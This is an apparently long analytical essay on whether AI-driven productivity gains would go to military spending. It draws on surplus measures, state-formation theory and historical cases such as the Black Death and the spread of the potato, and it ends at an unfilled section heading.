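# Will productivity gains from advanced AI be spent on military competition?

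## What counts as a surplus, and how to tell whether it went to the military

A surplus is the output left over after a population has met its basic subsistence needs. Citizens keep part of it to spend or save. The state takes another part, mostly through taxes, and spends it on soldiers, weapons, pensions, schools and its other activities. A technology that lets people produce more enlarges the surplus. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could enlarge it a great deal, and the countries furthest ahead in AI include military rivals, which might spend the gain on competing with each other in arms. Most of the evidence on whether they would comes from earlier gains, such as those from better harvests, industrialisation and oil.

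Economists discuss the choice between military and civilian goods as "guns and butter", an example of opportunity cost. Once every worker and machine is busy, a country that wants more guns has to accept less butter. Politicians have also used the comparison. Wikipedia's *Guns versus butter model* quotes Hermann Göring telling a German audience in the 1930s that "guns will make us powerful; butter will only make us fat", and Margaret Thatcher complaining in 1976 that the Soviets put guns over butter while Britain put almost everything over guns.

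For the present question "butter" is too coarse, because it has more than one owner. A Cato Institute analysis of American cold war spending therefore divides output into military purchases, all other government purchases and the private remainder. *The Economics of War* (2026) goes one step further and separates private consumption from private investment:

Y = C + I + G_c + G_m

Total output (Y) is divided into household consumption (C), business investment (I), civilian government spending (G_c) and military spending (G_m). If the military's share of Y falls, the difference may go to a bigger welfare state, which is part of G_c, or stay with households and firms as C and I.

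### Surplus domestic product

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the usual yardstick for what a state could spend on arms. Therese Anders, Jonathan Markowitz and Christopher Fariss objected to it in *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020). Some of GDP is the food and shelter without which people die, and no government can turn that part into battleships for long. They subtract it and call the remainder surplus domestic product (SDP). The formula, which Our World in Data quotes, is

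SDP = GDP − (365 × τ × population)

where τ is the cost of subsistence in dollars per person per day. The three researchers mainly use $3, and also try $2, $1 and $0. Where subsistence needs exceed GDP, they set SDP to zero.

Two hypothetical countries illustrate the effect of subtracting subsistence needs from GDP. Each has a GDP of $150 billion and spends $4.5 billion, or 3% of GDP, on its military, but the poor country has 100 million people and the rich one has 5 million. At $3 a day per person, the poor country needs $109.5 billion for subsistence, which leaves a surplus of $40.5 billion, and military spending is 11% of that surplus. The rich country needs about $5.5 billion, so its military spending is 3.1% of a surplus of $144.5 billion. The choice of threshold matters a good deal for the poor country, whose figure drops to under 6% at $2 a day, but hardly at all for the rich one.

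If both economies grow by 10% with no change in population, the rich country's surplus rises by about 10%, while the poor country's rises by 37%. Subsistence needs stay fixed, so all the growth adds to the surplus, which starts as a much smaller share of the poor country's economy. A small productivity gain can therefore greatly increase the resources a poor society has available for war.

This is the main reason to expect SDP to predict arming better than GDP does. Theories of international politics hold that states arm in response to the distribution of power, meaning the forces they and their rivals could field. GDP overstates the power of poor, populous states because it includes resources their people have already consumed. According to PoliSciData's *Bread Before Guns*, a summary of the 2020 paper, statistical models gave the theory mixed support when they measured resources by GDP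 and strong support when they used SDP instead. Because this result concerns the balance of resources between states, it does not by itself mean that a state whose surplus grows will spend a larger share of it on the military.

Michael Beckley reaches a similar position in *The power of nations* (2018). He deducts what a country pays to police, protect and serve its people as well as what it needs to feed them, and finds that net resources predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than gross ones. He approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. His best example is the nineteenth century, when Britain repeatedly prevailed over China without ever overtaking it in GDP. He points out that on a standard index of power, which adds up gross totals such as population and steel output, China passed Britain in 1907, five years before the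 Chinese government collapsed. *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, ISSF's scholarly discussion of his later book, restates the argument for present-day China and India, whose large outputs carry heavy welfare and security costs.

In the invented example above, the rich country is about three and a half times as strong as the poor one when measured by SDP, and twenty times as strong when measured by Beckley's product. SDP's advantage is that readers can see exactly what it subtracts and why.

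The weak point of this measure is its threshold. Three dollars a day is close to a biological floor, and no elected government could tax its citizens down to it. The economist Klaus Knorr set a higher threshold. A commentary at Mises Wire describes his "disposable surplus" as whatever exceeds the living standard that most of the population will politically accept. That standard rises as people get used to being richer, which may be why nobody has turned it into a simple formula. The idea of a surplus has also long been disputed. *The economic surplus* (Osborne, 2025) traces how Marx recast it as exploitation and how twentieth-century economists came to ask how a government might spend it better than free individuals would. Nearly all of a surplus already belongs to someone, though the word can suggest that it is unclaimed.

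For the countries leading in AI, the choice between GDP and SDP makes little practical difference. Subsistence at $3 a day is $1,095 a year, less than 2% of output in a country that produces $60,000 per person. Almost all growth in such a country's GDP therefore counts as surplus under SDP. How much of that surplus is available for arms, in Knorr's sense, depends on politics and is much harder to measure.

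### Three measures and one example

People who disagree about whether economic growth goes to the military are often measuring different things. One is the amount a state spends on its forces. Another is the military burden, which is that amount as a share of GDP. A third is the share of the gain, which is the rise in military spending over a period divided by the rise in total output over the same period. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while military spending goes from 4 to 6, the amount rises by 50%, the burden falls from 4% to 3%, and the share of the gain is 2%.

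| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| Amount spent on arms | 4 | 6 | up by half |
| Military burden | 4% | 3% | down by a quarter |
| Share of the gain | – | – | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |

This country's figures support both the claim that "growth feeds the military" and the claim that "growth favours welfare". It has 50% more to spend on weapons, which it could not have afforded as easily before, but 98 of the extra 100 went to something other than arms.

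The new burden is the average of the old burden and the military's share of the gain, weighted by how much of the final output is old and how much is new. Here old and new output are equal, so the new burden is 3%, midway between 4% and 2%. So the burden falls whenever the military's share of the gain is smaller than the old burden, even if the arms budget grows every year.

Which measure matters depends on who is asking. A neighbour whose output stayed at 100, and who also used to spend 4, must raise its own burden from 4% to 6% to match a force that now costs 6, even though the richer state is devoting a smaller part of its income to arms. A taxpayer in the growing country cares more about the burden. Anyone who wants to know what became of the productivity gain needs the share of the gain that went to the military.

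Even together, the three measures leave out the size of the government's whole budget, so we also need to look at it wherever figures exist. If the budget rose from 20 to 60, then 2 of the extra 40 went to arms and 38 to civilian programmes, and the second speaker is right about welfare in the strict sense. If it rose only from 20 to 22, the three measures would be the same, but the state would have spent all its new revenue on arms and left the rest of the gain with its citizens.

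Real states can also spend more on arms as they grow richer while arms take up a smaller share of what they have. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation between economic surplus and military spending is higher now than at any point in the last two hundred years. It also repeats an earlier analysis and finds that a rise in GDP increases military spending five times as much as the earlier estimate implied. Both findings are about amounts. The average military burden, which is spending as a share of GDP, fell during part of the same recent period. *Cutting the Geopolitical Ties* (2025) cites a significant fall between 1990 and the mid-2000s in a group of 77 countries that account for 90% of world military spending.

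Countries can differ widely in how much of their growth goes to the military. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001) covers five great powers during their industrial take-off. In the non-war years between 1870 and 1913, the share of output that France, Germany and the United States spent on their armed forces did not rise dramatically, while Japan's share more than doubled. By the averaging rule above, the military must have taken more than twice as large a share of Japan's added output as it had taken of the original output.

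### What an AI surplus would be

The most familiar form of an AI surplus would be more output per worker. If the same number of people produce more, GDP rises while subsistence needs stay the same, so SDP rises by the same amount as GDP. Forecasters disagree widely about how large this effect will be.

Labour freed by AI adds to the surplus only when the workers start producing something else. If a firm uses AI to make the same output with half its staff, total output has not changed and everyone still has to eat, so SDP stays the same. In the meantime, the change affects who receives the income and how many people are free to retrain, live on public support or enlist.

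AI could also make research cheaper, including research on drugs and missiles. Some of this gain would reach GDP later, as new products. Some would never appear in any of the three measures, because they measure money. If research became cheaper, a defence ministry could get better weapons from the same budget, and its measured burden would not change.

### From surplus to arms

A gain in output reaches the military in two steps. The state must first take part of the gain, which depends on state capacity, its ability to tax, administer and enforce. The government then divides what it has taken between military and civilian uses. The military's share of the gain is therefore the fraction the state takes multiplied by the fraction of that revenue that goes to the military. In the example where the budget rose from 20 to 60, this is 40% times 5%, or 2%. The military's share will be small if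 the government can barely tax, however warlike it is, or if it taxes effectively but has a large pension bill.

Rivals then react to what they see, and their reaction can change how the surplus is divided the next year. Castillo and colleagues thought this was the most important link. Of the three motives they considered (ambition, fear of foreign threats, and a shaky government's wish for legitimacy at home), only ambition would lead growth by itself to raise the military's share, while fear fit the historical record most consistently. The last step concerns the workers the new technology displaces. They may become soldiers, welfare claimants or rebels, and which they become affects both what the state must spend and what it fears.

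### Why past episodes are hard to count

Societies have suddenly grown more productive only a few times, which limits what we can learn from counting how often the gain went to war. Castillo and colleagues divided the years from 1870 to 1939 into three periods, which gave them fifteen episodes for five powers. They judged that fear helped drive military spending in twelve episodes and ambition in nine, including six in which both did. Fifteen cases are too few to show which motive would have been enough alone.

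Annual budgets supply more numbers, but seventy years of data amount to far fewer than seventy independent tests, because in the same study the best predictor of a country's military spending was its military spending the year before. That study found no consistent positive link between output and military spending, while Barnum and colleagues found a strong one. Their newer work draws on far more sources and explicitly models measurement error, so it deserves more weight on how the amount of military spending changes with output.

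One reason to track arms spending rather than wars is that wars are infrequent, which makes trends hard to establish. The gaps between them are so long that a few decades of relative peace prove nothing statistically, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) adds that the choice of which conflicts to include, which variable to track and what to call a change can lead to opposite conclusions about the trend. Another reason is that most states arm most of the time, at great expense. Coe and Dalton (2023) took the few wars with comprehensive cost estimates, found the highest ratio of hidden costs to easily measured ones, and applied that ratio to every other war. They conclude that arming has cost humanity more than war, even when the cost of war is deliberately overestimated in this way.

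Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments at war pay for inventions, and inventions make new kinds of war possible, so the two tend to arrive in the same decades. Arms spending can also raise output directly. In the simple model of *The Economics of War*, where households spend part of each extra pound they receive, higher military spending raises output and employment in the short run. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) reports a broad consensus that economies expand when governments build up their forces. When this happens, the arms programme has itself produced part of the gain whose military share is being measured, and an extra pound of military spending need not reduce civilian spending by a full pound.

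Historical data also omit many states. The standard list of sovereign states, from the Correlates of War project, required diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, showed that this rule left out entire state systems, and they counted 363 states. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *States and their international relations since 1816*, raised the number to 482. Many states that neighbours or empires absorbed early also left few budget records. States that spent their surplus on civilian goods and lost their independence are easy to overlook, and so are states that ruined themselves through military spending. It is therefore hard to say in which direction the surviving records are biased.

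The figures for the states that did survive are often poor. For most countries, population estimates before 1500 are little more than guesses, according to *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. Because SDP multiplies population by the subsistence threshold, a 10% error in population changes the surplus by 27% for the populous country in the earlier example, if GDP is unchanged. Military spending is uncertain even for the United States, the best-documented state. *Don’t just click 'download'* argues that existing databases fail to capture the full burden of American military spending. Barnum and colleagues address such problems by treating true spending as a hidden quantity that many sources report with different errors. Their dataset merges 76 spending variables and estimates the missing values, as ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*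 (2026) explains. This gives a range for each country and year, which is much better than a single false number but can't make up for records that were never kept.

Simply counting the wars that followed booms would be of little use, because there are few cases and the figures are uneven. Each historical section therefore ends by recording, for each episode, the amount of military spending, the military burden and the share of the gain that went to the military.

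## How war and taxation built states

A government can spend on its army only what it collects. Until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal estates and to levy taxes only for war. By the 1780s European governments taxed in peacetime too, and several kept permanent forces of more than 150,000 men. State-formation theory is mostly about how much of a society's output the state can take, and its best-known claim is that rulers learned to take more because they had to pay for wars.

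### Output that a ruler can take

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the rise of states depended more on which crops people grew than on how much they harvested. They reject the oldest account of the state, in which farming raised yields and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and scribes. Cereals ripen all at once and have to last the year, so farmers store them where a tax collector can find them, seize a part and carry it to a distant court. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and once dug up it is heavy with water and soon rots. A village may therefore grow plenty of cassava and still have nothing worth collecting as tax.

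They also argue that taxation produces the surplus, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect. In their Malthusian reasoning, a population grows until it eats everything its land yields. Suppose that N farmers on a fixed area grow 10√N rations a year and that each needs one ration to live. Without a tax, the population settles at 100 farmers, who grow 100 rations and eat them all. If a ruler takes a tenth of every harvest, the population falls to 81. Each farmer then has more land, and together they grow 90 rations. They eat 81 and hand over the other nine, a surplus that did not exist before the tax.

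Bandits can take stored grain as easily as a state can. In the argument's formal model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can take, and cereals, which bandits loot or a state taxes. A state survives only if its grain tax covers the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. This requires cereals to be so much more productive than tubers that farmers grow them despite the tax.

For their main test, Mayshar and colleagues used 1,248 pre-industrial societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas* database. A strong ruler might force people to grow grain, so the researchers predicted each society's crop from estimates of how many more calories cereals would yield than roots in the local climate. Reliance on cereals raised political hierarchy by more than one step on a five-step scale, about the difference between a large chiefdom and a state. Land fertility made no difference once they accounted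 for the crop. They found the same pattern after 1492, when the exchange of crops between the Old World and the New changed which regions favoured grain. The evidence on taxation itself is much more limited, because it covers only 56 societies.

Related and neighbouring cultures are not independent cases, which weakens comparisons between cultures. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, dealt with this by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimating the order in which traits appeared. In their model, only societies with grain became states, and they did so at a low rate. Intensive farming doubled the rate at which societies became states, but states adopted intensive farming at six times the rate of other societies, which fits the idea that rulers bring about the surplus they live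 on.

Fourteen of the 90 states with crop data, however, relied mainly on something other than grain. Ten of them relied on roots or tubers, and most of the fourteen were in tropical Africa. Among the 241 societies in the Atlantic–Congo language family, Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states. David Schönholzer and Pieter François, whose work the blog post *The Origins of States* summarises, doubt that crop type explains early states anywhere. They argue that states formed in rich environments that people could not easily leave. Although the two explanations disagree about crops, both depend on farmers being easy to tax, either because they could not hide the harvest or because they could not leave.

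### Tilly's cycle

Grain may explain why some rulers could tax at all, but Europeans had grown it for thousands of years before their taxes soared. The sociologist Charles Tilly attributed the rise to war, writing in 1975 that "War made the state, and the state made war". He explained how in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), comparing rulers to racketeers who charge people for protection against dangers they partly create. In an example he takes from the historian Frederic Lane, a prince needs 50 million pounds to hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects. If he collects 75 million in taxes for this purpose, he keeps 25 million as tribute.

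The cycle started when a lord fought his neighbours and needed men, food and money, which he took from the people he controlled. To do so he had to employ collectors, accountants and judges, and disarm or buy off the local magnates who would otherwise have kept the proceeds. The officials stayed on after the war, and with their help he could afford a bigger one. Rulers who put little effort into war were likely to lose their territory, so rulers had to keep up with their rivals. In Tilly's account, none of them set out to build a national state.

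Debts from one war carried over into the next. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5%, to fight the emperor Charles V. The French crown owed 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, or about eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rose in wartime and rarely fell all the way back, a pattern economists call a ratchet. In Britain they rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

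The size of a state's bureaucracy depended on what there was to tax. Prussia, with a small population, needed an enormous bureaucracy to support an army as large as its neighbours'. England managed with a relatively small one because much of its wealth moved through ports, where officials could tax it more cheaply than land. Where subjects resisted hard enough, rulers conceded assemblies, courts of appeal and guarantees of rights, which limited what later rulers could do.

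Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". It sketches a mechanism but leaves open how large the effect of war was and why the cycle ran in some countries and stalled in others. Economists later studied both questions.

### When money began to win wars

Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat the power to tax as an investment. A government pays now for officials and records that will bring in revenue later, and it has more reason to do so if it expects to need the money for something everybody wants, such as defence against invasion. According to *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015), Besley and Persson's main empirical finding is that countries with a more warlike past have greater fiscal capacity today. Gennaioli and Voth raise two objections. The first is that a ruler who can raise money easily may be more tempted to fight, in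 which case the strong state caused the wars. The second is that many wars between 1600 and 1800 served the glory of a prince and did little for anyone else.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman builds that second point into his theory. In his tournament model, two rulers compete for a prize, such as territory or glory, while their subjects bear most of the cost. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the two sides' combined military effort. Effort also costs him something politically, because taxes provoke resistance. If the prize is worth P and a unit of effort costs the two rulers c₁ and c₂, the standard solution for such a contest is

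total military effort = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

If two rulers compete for a prize worth 100 and each has a cost of 1 per unit of resources, they put in 50 units between them. If taxation becomes half as costly for both, the total doubles to 100, even though the prize is worth no more to them. A ruler whose costs are far higher than his rival's will stay out, so there is no contest. Hoffman argues that western European kings had tempting prizes, low political costs and well-matched rivals for centuries, and that they improved their gunpowder weapons as they fought. Eloranta and Hoffman conclude in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that Europeans came out of the period with a comparative advantage in violence.

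Neither model explains the timing. War was already common in medieval Europe, but it produced no comparable states there. Gennaioli and Voth propose that the rising cost of war made the difference. Cannon could knock down a medieval wall in hours, so engineers designed low earthen fortresses faced with brick, which could hold out for months but were ruinously expensive. Soldiers with firearms needed training, so rulers kept them on the payroll in peacetime. Rulers also had to pay for warships and dockyards. As war grew more expensive, victory depended more on money.

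In their model each of two rulers can pay to centralise tax collection, against the opposition of local lords who would like to keep the revenue. The winner of a war takes the future revenues of both sides, apart from whatever the fighting destroys. A ruler therefore gains by attacking when

p × σ × (own revenue + rival's revenue) > own revenue

where p is the ruler's chance of winning and σ is the share of revenue that survives the war. Suppose one ruler collects 100, the other collects 50, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total, which leaves 135 for the winner. If money makes no difference in battle, each side has an even chance, so a war is worth 67.5 to either. The poor ruler gains by attacking and the rich one would rather keep the peace. If money raises the rich ruler's chance to 80%, a war is worth 108 to the rich ruler and 27 to the poor one, and now the rich ruler attacks.

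When money has little effect on who wins wars, a ruler who builds up a treasury is as likely as not to lose it to a poorer neighbour, so the threat of war discourages state-building. When money matters a good deal, rulers of cohesive countries invest heavily in building their states, but rulers of divided countries do better to give up because they would first have to overcome many local lords. When money matters even more, all rulers invest.

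Gennaioli and Voth tested how money affected the outcomes of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 by comparing the tax revenues of the states on each side. About 255 of the battles had complete data. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the richer side's revenue advantage raised its chance of winning from 54.5% to 62.8%. A larger population gave no consistent advantage. The richer side won less than half the time before 1650, but afterward it won more often than it lost, especially when its revenue lead was large.

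The contrast between the two periods is less certain than it looks. Only 38 of the battles with complete data took place before 1650. The estimated effect of money rises from 0.45 in the early period to 0.62 in the later one, a small difference given how imprecise both estimates are. The later estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

Gennaioli and Voth's evidence on taxation covers 17 states and bears more directly on Tilly. They measured tax pressure as revenue per head in days of an urban worker's wages. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 around 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Polish revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth by 1780, and Poland's neighbours then divided up the whole country. Before 1650, states that fought more than average fell behind the others in raising taxes, whether they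 were cohesive or divided. After 1650, the cohesive states among them moved slightly ahead, while the divided ones still fell behind. Gennaioli and Voth do not claim that these correlations identify causes. Still, their theory can explain why frequent war went with weaker taxation for a century and a half, which a simple version of "war makes states" would not predict.

### What early modern states spent on war

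Rulers spent most of the money they raised on their armies and navies. Eloranta and Hoffman give the military's share of state budgets for three countries.

| Period | England/Britain | France | Prussia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690s | 82% (1690) | 76% (1690–99) | – |
| 1720s | 68% (1720) | 35% (1726) | 75% (1721–30) |
| 1750s | 62% (1752) | 41% (1751) | 90% (1751–60) |
| 1770s | 89% (1780) | 30% (1775) | 91% (1771–80) |
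| Around 1790 | 63% (1790) | 25% (1788) | 78% (1781–90) |

The French column can mislead, because France was at peace in all four of the later years and the figures appear to leave out debt service. Historians usually put interest and repayments at about half of royal spending on the eve of the Revolution. Most of that debt came from earlier wars, so war and its debts together took roughly three-quarters of the budget in 1788, a similar share to what war alone had taken a century before.

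Other monarchies spent at least as large a share of their budgets on the military. *Wars and State-Making Reconsidered* (Pincus and Robinson, 2016) collects estimates of 88% for Denmark, 90% for Russia under Peter the Great and 93% for the Austrian Habsburgs. The Dutch Republic, which had no king, spent over 80%. The paper also cites nearly 80% for the Roman Empire and 78% for Egypt under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled there before the Romans. Budgets consisting mostly of military spending therefore existed long before 1500 and outside Europe, and the change in early modern Europe was in the size of the budget.

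Britain was a partial exception. Pincus and Robinson calculate that about 35% of British spending in the 1720s went to social or economic purposes, and that the civil share at times reached 45% that decade. The money paid for schoolmasters, Scottish roads and support for refugees. Over the following decades Parliament also paid for Westminster Bridge, hurricane relief in Barbados and Jamaica, and the settlement of Nova Scotia, where civil works cost more than £500,000. The official accounts leave out bounties, which were subsidies the customs and excise offices paid before the revenue reached the Treasury. In 1750 bounties came to £373,442, nearly all for corn, and including them would raise recorded civil spending by over a third.

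These percentages exclude interest and loan repayments. The table's figures for Britain in the 1720s closely match them, so they probably exclude interest too. Britain had run up its debt mainly during major wars, so counting interest as a cost of war would make the civil share much smaller. Even so, the British government spent money on non-military purposes during its arms competition with France, and it spent more on them in peacetime.

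### Where war did not build states

Pincus and Robinson conclude more broadly from the British case that politics, not war, made the British state. In the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, the Whigs wanted large armies in Europe, heavy borrowing and new markets for British manufactures. The Tories wanted a fleet to seize territory in South America, a strategy that would pay for itself and allow a smaller state at home. Each party chose the war that suited the society it wanted. Parliament could also reverse a wartime buildup. In the late 1690s Tory politicians forced William III to cut his army from 66,000 men to fewer than 10,000. The Dutch scaled back after the War of the Spanish Succession, although they had been on the winning side. This is good evidence that politicians still had a choice under military rivalry, but weaker evidence that war was unimportant, since both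 parties were arguing about how to fight France and Spain, and taxes and debts rose under either.

Other critics question when European states began to form and whether war determined which ones survived. Anna Grzymala-Busse traces much of the European state to the medieval church, which kept records, ran courts and collected taxes before most kings could, and which supplied them with trained clerks. If she is right, the rulers who fought the gunpowder wars had inherited their basic tools of government. Scott Abramson disputes that war eliminated small states. Small, rich states survived for centuries in the most commercial parts of Europe, during the period when the cost of war should have destroyed them. Tilly himself noted that until the eighteenth century the greatest powers were maritime states, such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, whose strength came more from trade and credit than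 from land. This matters a lot for how a surplus is divided, because a small state with money could buy protection without becoming like Prussia.

The theory is weakest outside Europe. Miguel Centeno found that nineteenth-century Latin American governments fought fewer and more limited wars than European ones, and paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. They ended up with debts, politically powerful armies and little ability to tax their own citizens. Jeffrey Herbst argues that land in Africa was plentiful and people were scarce, so rulers had little reason to pay to defend and administer distant territory. After independence, other governments recognised African states' borders however weak the states were. Tilly had already observed that new states often got their weapons and training from a foreign patron, so their armies grew without the long bargaining over taxes that had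 constrained European rulers.

Defenders reply that war builds states only under certain conditions. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* collects the ones scholars have proposed. Rivalry leads to state-building if the state already has a fair amount of capacity, and if the population is dense enough that losing territory would be worse than fighting for it. It also helps if society is cohesive or has inclusive political institutions, so that people can agree to pool resources, and if money can decide who wins. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* adds credible budgets to the list. It covers ten early modern polities, all of which reformed their budgets at least once. Parliaments that trusted the government to spend money as agreed should have granted more taxes, and lenders who expected repayment should have lent more. The state could then outspend its enemies in wars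 that usually ended when one side ran out of funds.

Replies of this kind risk making the theory impossible to disprove, because every counterexample can be met with another condition. Gennaioli and Voth avoid this better than most. Their condition (how much money matters) implies that war should go with weaker taxation in one period and with divergence in the next, which could have turned out to be false.

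Comparison with Asia also suggests that war alone was not enough to build states that could tax heavily. Eloranta and Hoffman report that in the seventeenth century western Europeans paid far more tax per head than people in China or the Ottoman Empire, measured in silver or in days of unskilled labour, and that the gap probably widened after 1700. Differences in income or in the frequency of war do not explain the gap. Eloranta and Hoffman suspect that rulers of very large empires could not control their own tax officials, and that western European rulers gained by bargaining with representative assemblies.

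China between 475 and 221 BC seems to support Tilly's theory, although Gennaioli and Voth cite it as a case of war without state-building. The wars of that period ended when the kingdom of Qin, which had registered its population, conscripted its peasants and ruled through appointed officials, conquered all the others. So war has probably built states outside Europe too, but not everywhere that rulers fought. The theory describes how tax states formed in western and central Europe between about 1650 and 1800 reasonably well, but it does not hold for rulers in general.

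### What became of the gain

The main European powers together collected 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 and 4,400 tons around 1780, according to Gennaioli and Voth, who also estimate that military costs regularly made up 80% or more of government spending. If 80% of revenue went to the military at both dates, military spending rose from about 170 to about 3,500 tons, taking roughly four-fifths of the added revenue. Silver lost some of its value over the period, but far too little to account for the increase.

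The military burden is harder to establish because it requires figures for total output. In Britain it must have risen steeply, since tax pressure rose tenfold while the military kept most of the budget. Taxes took 15% and later 24% of British national income, which limited the burden they could finance, though borrowing allowed higher spending in wartime. In the Ottoman Empire, where tax pressure fell, the burden probably did not rise. The military's share of the gain in output cannot be calculated from budgets alone, but wherever the burden rose, the military must have taken a larger share of the added output than it had taken of the old.

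The theory predicts that more of a new surplus will go to arms if it takes a form that tax officials can find, if a rival of similar strength exists, if money buys military advantage, and if taxing it does not split the country. In Hoffman's contest, anything that makes revenue easier to raise increases military effort on both sides, even if nobody becomes more ambitious. But in Gennaioli and Voth's model, if money stopped deciding wars, the richer state would have more to lose from a war and less reason to build up its revenue.

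The United States and China are rivals, and both already have large tax administrations, so either could tax gains from AI and spend the revenue on defence without first building a new kind of state. The early modern record is a poor guide to how they would divide that revenue, because its figure of 80% for the military's share comes from governments that paid few pensions and ran few schools or hospitals. The nearest precedent is Britain, which had the largest civil programmes of the period. The military's share of the British budget ranged from 62% to 89% between 1690 and 1800, depending largely on whether the country was at war.

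## Did better harvests bring more war?

Before factories, most surplus came from the land, so farming societies provide the oldest evidence on how a gain in output affects military competition. The findings of two studies of Europe seem to conflict. In the first, the Black Death made the survivors richer, rulers taxed their new wealth, and more war followed. In the second, a new crop that fed more people from the same field reduced fighting where it grew well.

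### Plague, taxes and war

The first argument comes from *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013). The plague killed between a third and half of Europeans from 1348 to 1350. Each survivor had more land to work, and English wages roughly doubled even though harvests did not improve. By the Malthusian reasoning of the last section, this gain should have vanished as the population recovered. Wages did fall from their peak but mostly stayed above their old level, and income per head in western Europe rose by about 30% between 1500 and 1700.

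Voigtländer and Voth's explanation begins with household spending. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on cloth, ironware and furniture. In England, the prices of linen, nails and bricks rose relative to wheat after the plague and peaked 50 to 80 years later. Most such goods came from towns, so towns grew. The share of Europeans living in cities of more than 10,000 people rose from about 3% to 9% in the three centuries after the plague. Rulers could tax this commercial wealth more easily than peasants' grain. Across seven countries between 1509 and 1789, tax revenue per head, relative to wages, was closely correlated with the urban share (a correlation of 0.87).

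Rulers spent most of the revenue on war. Voigtländer and Voth calculate that war affected about 12% of Europe's population in 1500 and roughly half around 1700. Armies killed mainly by carrying disease. A force of 6,000 men that marched from La Rochelle to northern Italy may have spread a plague that killed a million people. Crowded cities and long-distance trade also raised death rates. These deaths kept land plentiful, which kept incomes high and sustained tax revenue. In the model, war accounts for about four percentage points of the six-point rise in the urban share of the population.

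Higher wages also make soldiers more expensive, which should discourage war. In Voigtländer and Voth's model, rulers can still hire more soldiers because they tax the surplus, the income above subsistence, which grows faster than wages. Income per head rises from about 10% above subsistence in 1300 to about 30% above it in 1700, so the surplus triples while income grows by less than a fifth. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that rulers took about 52% of the surplus, which was about 5% of all income in 1300 and 12% in 1700. A ruler who spent all his revenue on troops, and paid them the average income, could therefore have hired about 5 in every 100 people before the plague and 12 in every 100 by 1700.

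The plague also struck China, but the same chain of events did not follow. Europe's great powers were at war in nine years out of ten between 1500 and 1800, while China saw wars or armed uprisings in about one year in five. Chinese cities were no deadlier than the countryside. When the model includes these two differences, Chinese incomes fall back to their old level. Higher incomes led to more war only where rulers had rivals nearby to fight.

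This argument rests on a calibrated model, which is weaker evidence than a test. Voigtländer and Voth took plausible values from historical research and checked that the model could reproduce the growth of towns and population. They did not compare regions that gained more from the plague with regions that gained less. Their war data start in 1500, a century and a half after the plague, and fighting peaked in the seventeenth century, well after English wages had peaked. The model cannot explain that timing, because they set its war parameter so that the effect would be greatest in 1650. They estimated the link between revenue and war by comparing tax revenue with the number of battles in each 25-year period. Since wars also raise taxes, as in Tilly's cycle, this comparison cannot establish which came first.

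### Potatoes and battles

The spread of the potato comes closer to a natural experiment. The potato reached Europe from South America in the sixteenth century and became a field crop in the late seventeenth. It yields far more calories per acre than wheat or barley. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Potato Ushered in an Era of Peace* (2018), a family of four could live on about a third as much land as before. But potatoes grow well only in some places, so *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900* (Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) could compare places that gained a lot with places that gained little.

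The study divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into 274 squares, each 400 km wide, and the years from 1401 to 1900 into ten 50-year periods. It used two historical catalogues to count the battles in each square and period, counting a long battle once for every calendar year it lasted. The average was 1.79 battles per square per period. For each square, the study also used a United Nations estimate of how well potatoes would grow there without irrigation or modern inputs. It used this estimate instead of planting records because those are scarce and because war itself influenced what people planted. Frederick the Great, for instance, learned the value of potatoes in the 1740s by watching them keep peasants alive while armies ravaged the land.

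The core of their equation is

battles = β × (potato suitability × after 1700) + square effect + period effect + controls

The square effect removes permanent differences between places, such as mountains, and the period effect removes changes that affected the whole region equally, such as better cannon. The estimate therefore measures how fighting changed after 1700 on land suited to potatoes, relative to fighting elsewhere. The main control is suitability for older crops such as wheat and rye.

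Iyigun and colleagues estimated β at −11.30. A square with potato suitability one standard deviation (0.154) higher therefore had 1.74 fewer battles per period (11.30 × 0.154). That reduction is 0.26 standard deviations of the battle count and nearly as large as the average count. However, potato and wheat suitability have a correlation of 0.96, so few squares differ by a full standard deviation in one while matching in the other, and the typical effect was probably smaller.

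The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 4.67 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.2 fewer battles, so it is significant at the 5% level, not at the 1% level the paper reports. Kellogg Insight says that potatoes explain 26% of the variation in conflict, but this misinterprets the effect of 0.26 standard deviations, which is not a share of variation explained.

### Why more food might mean less fighting

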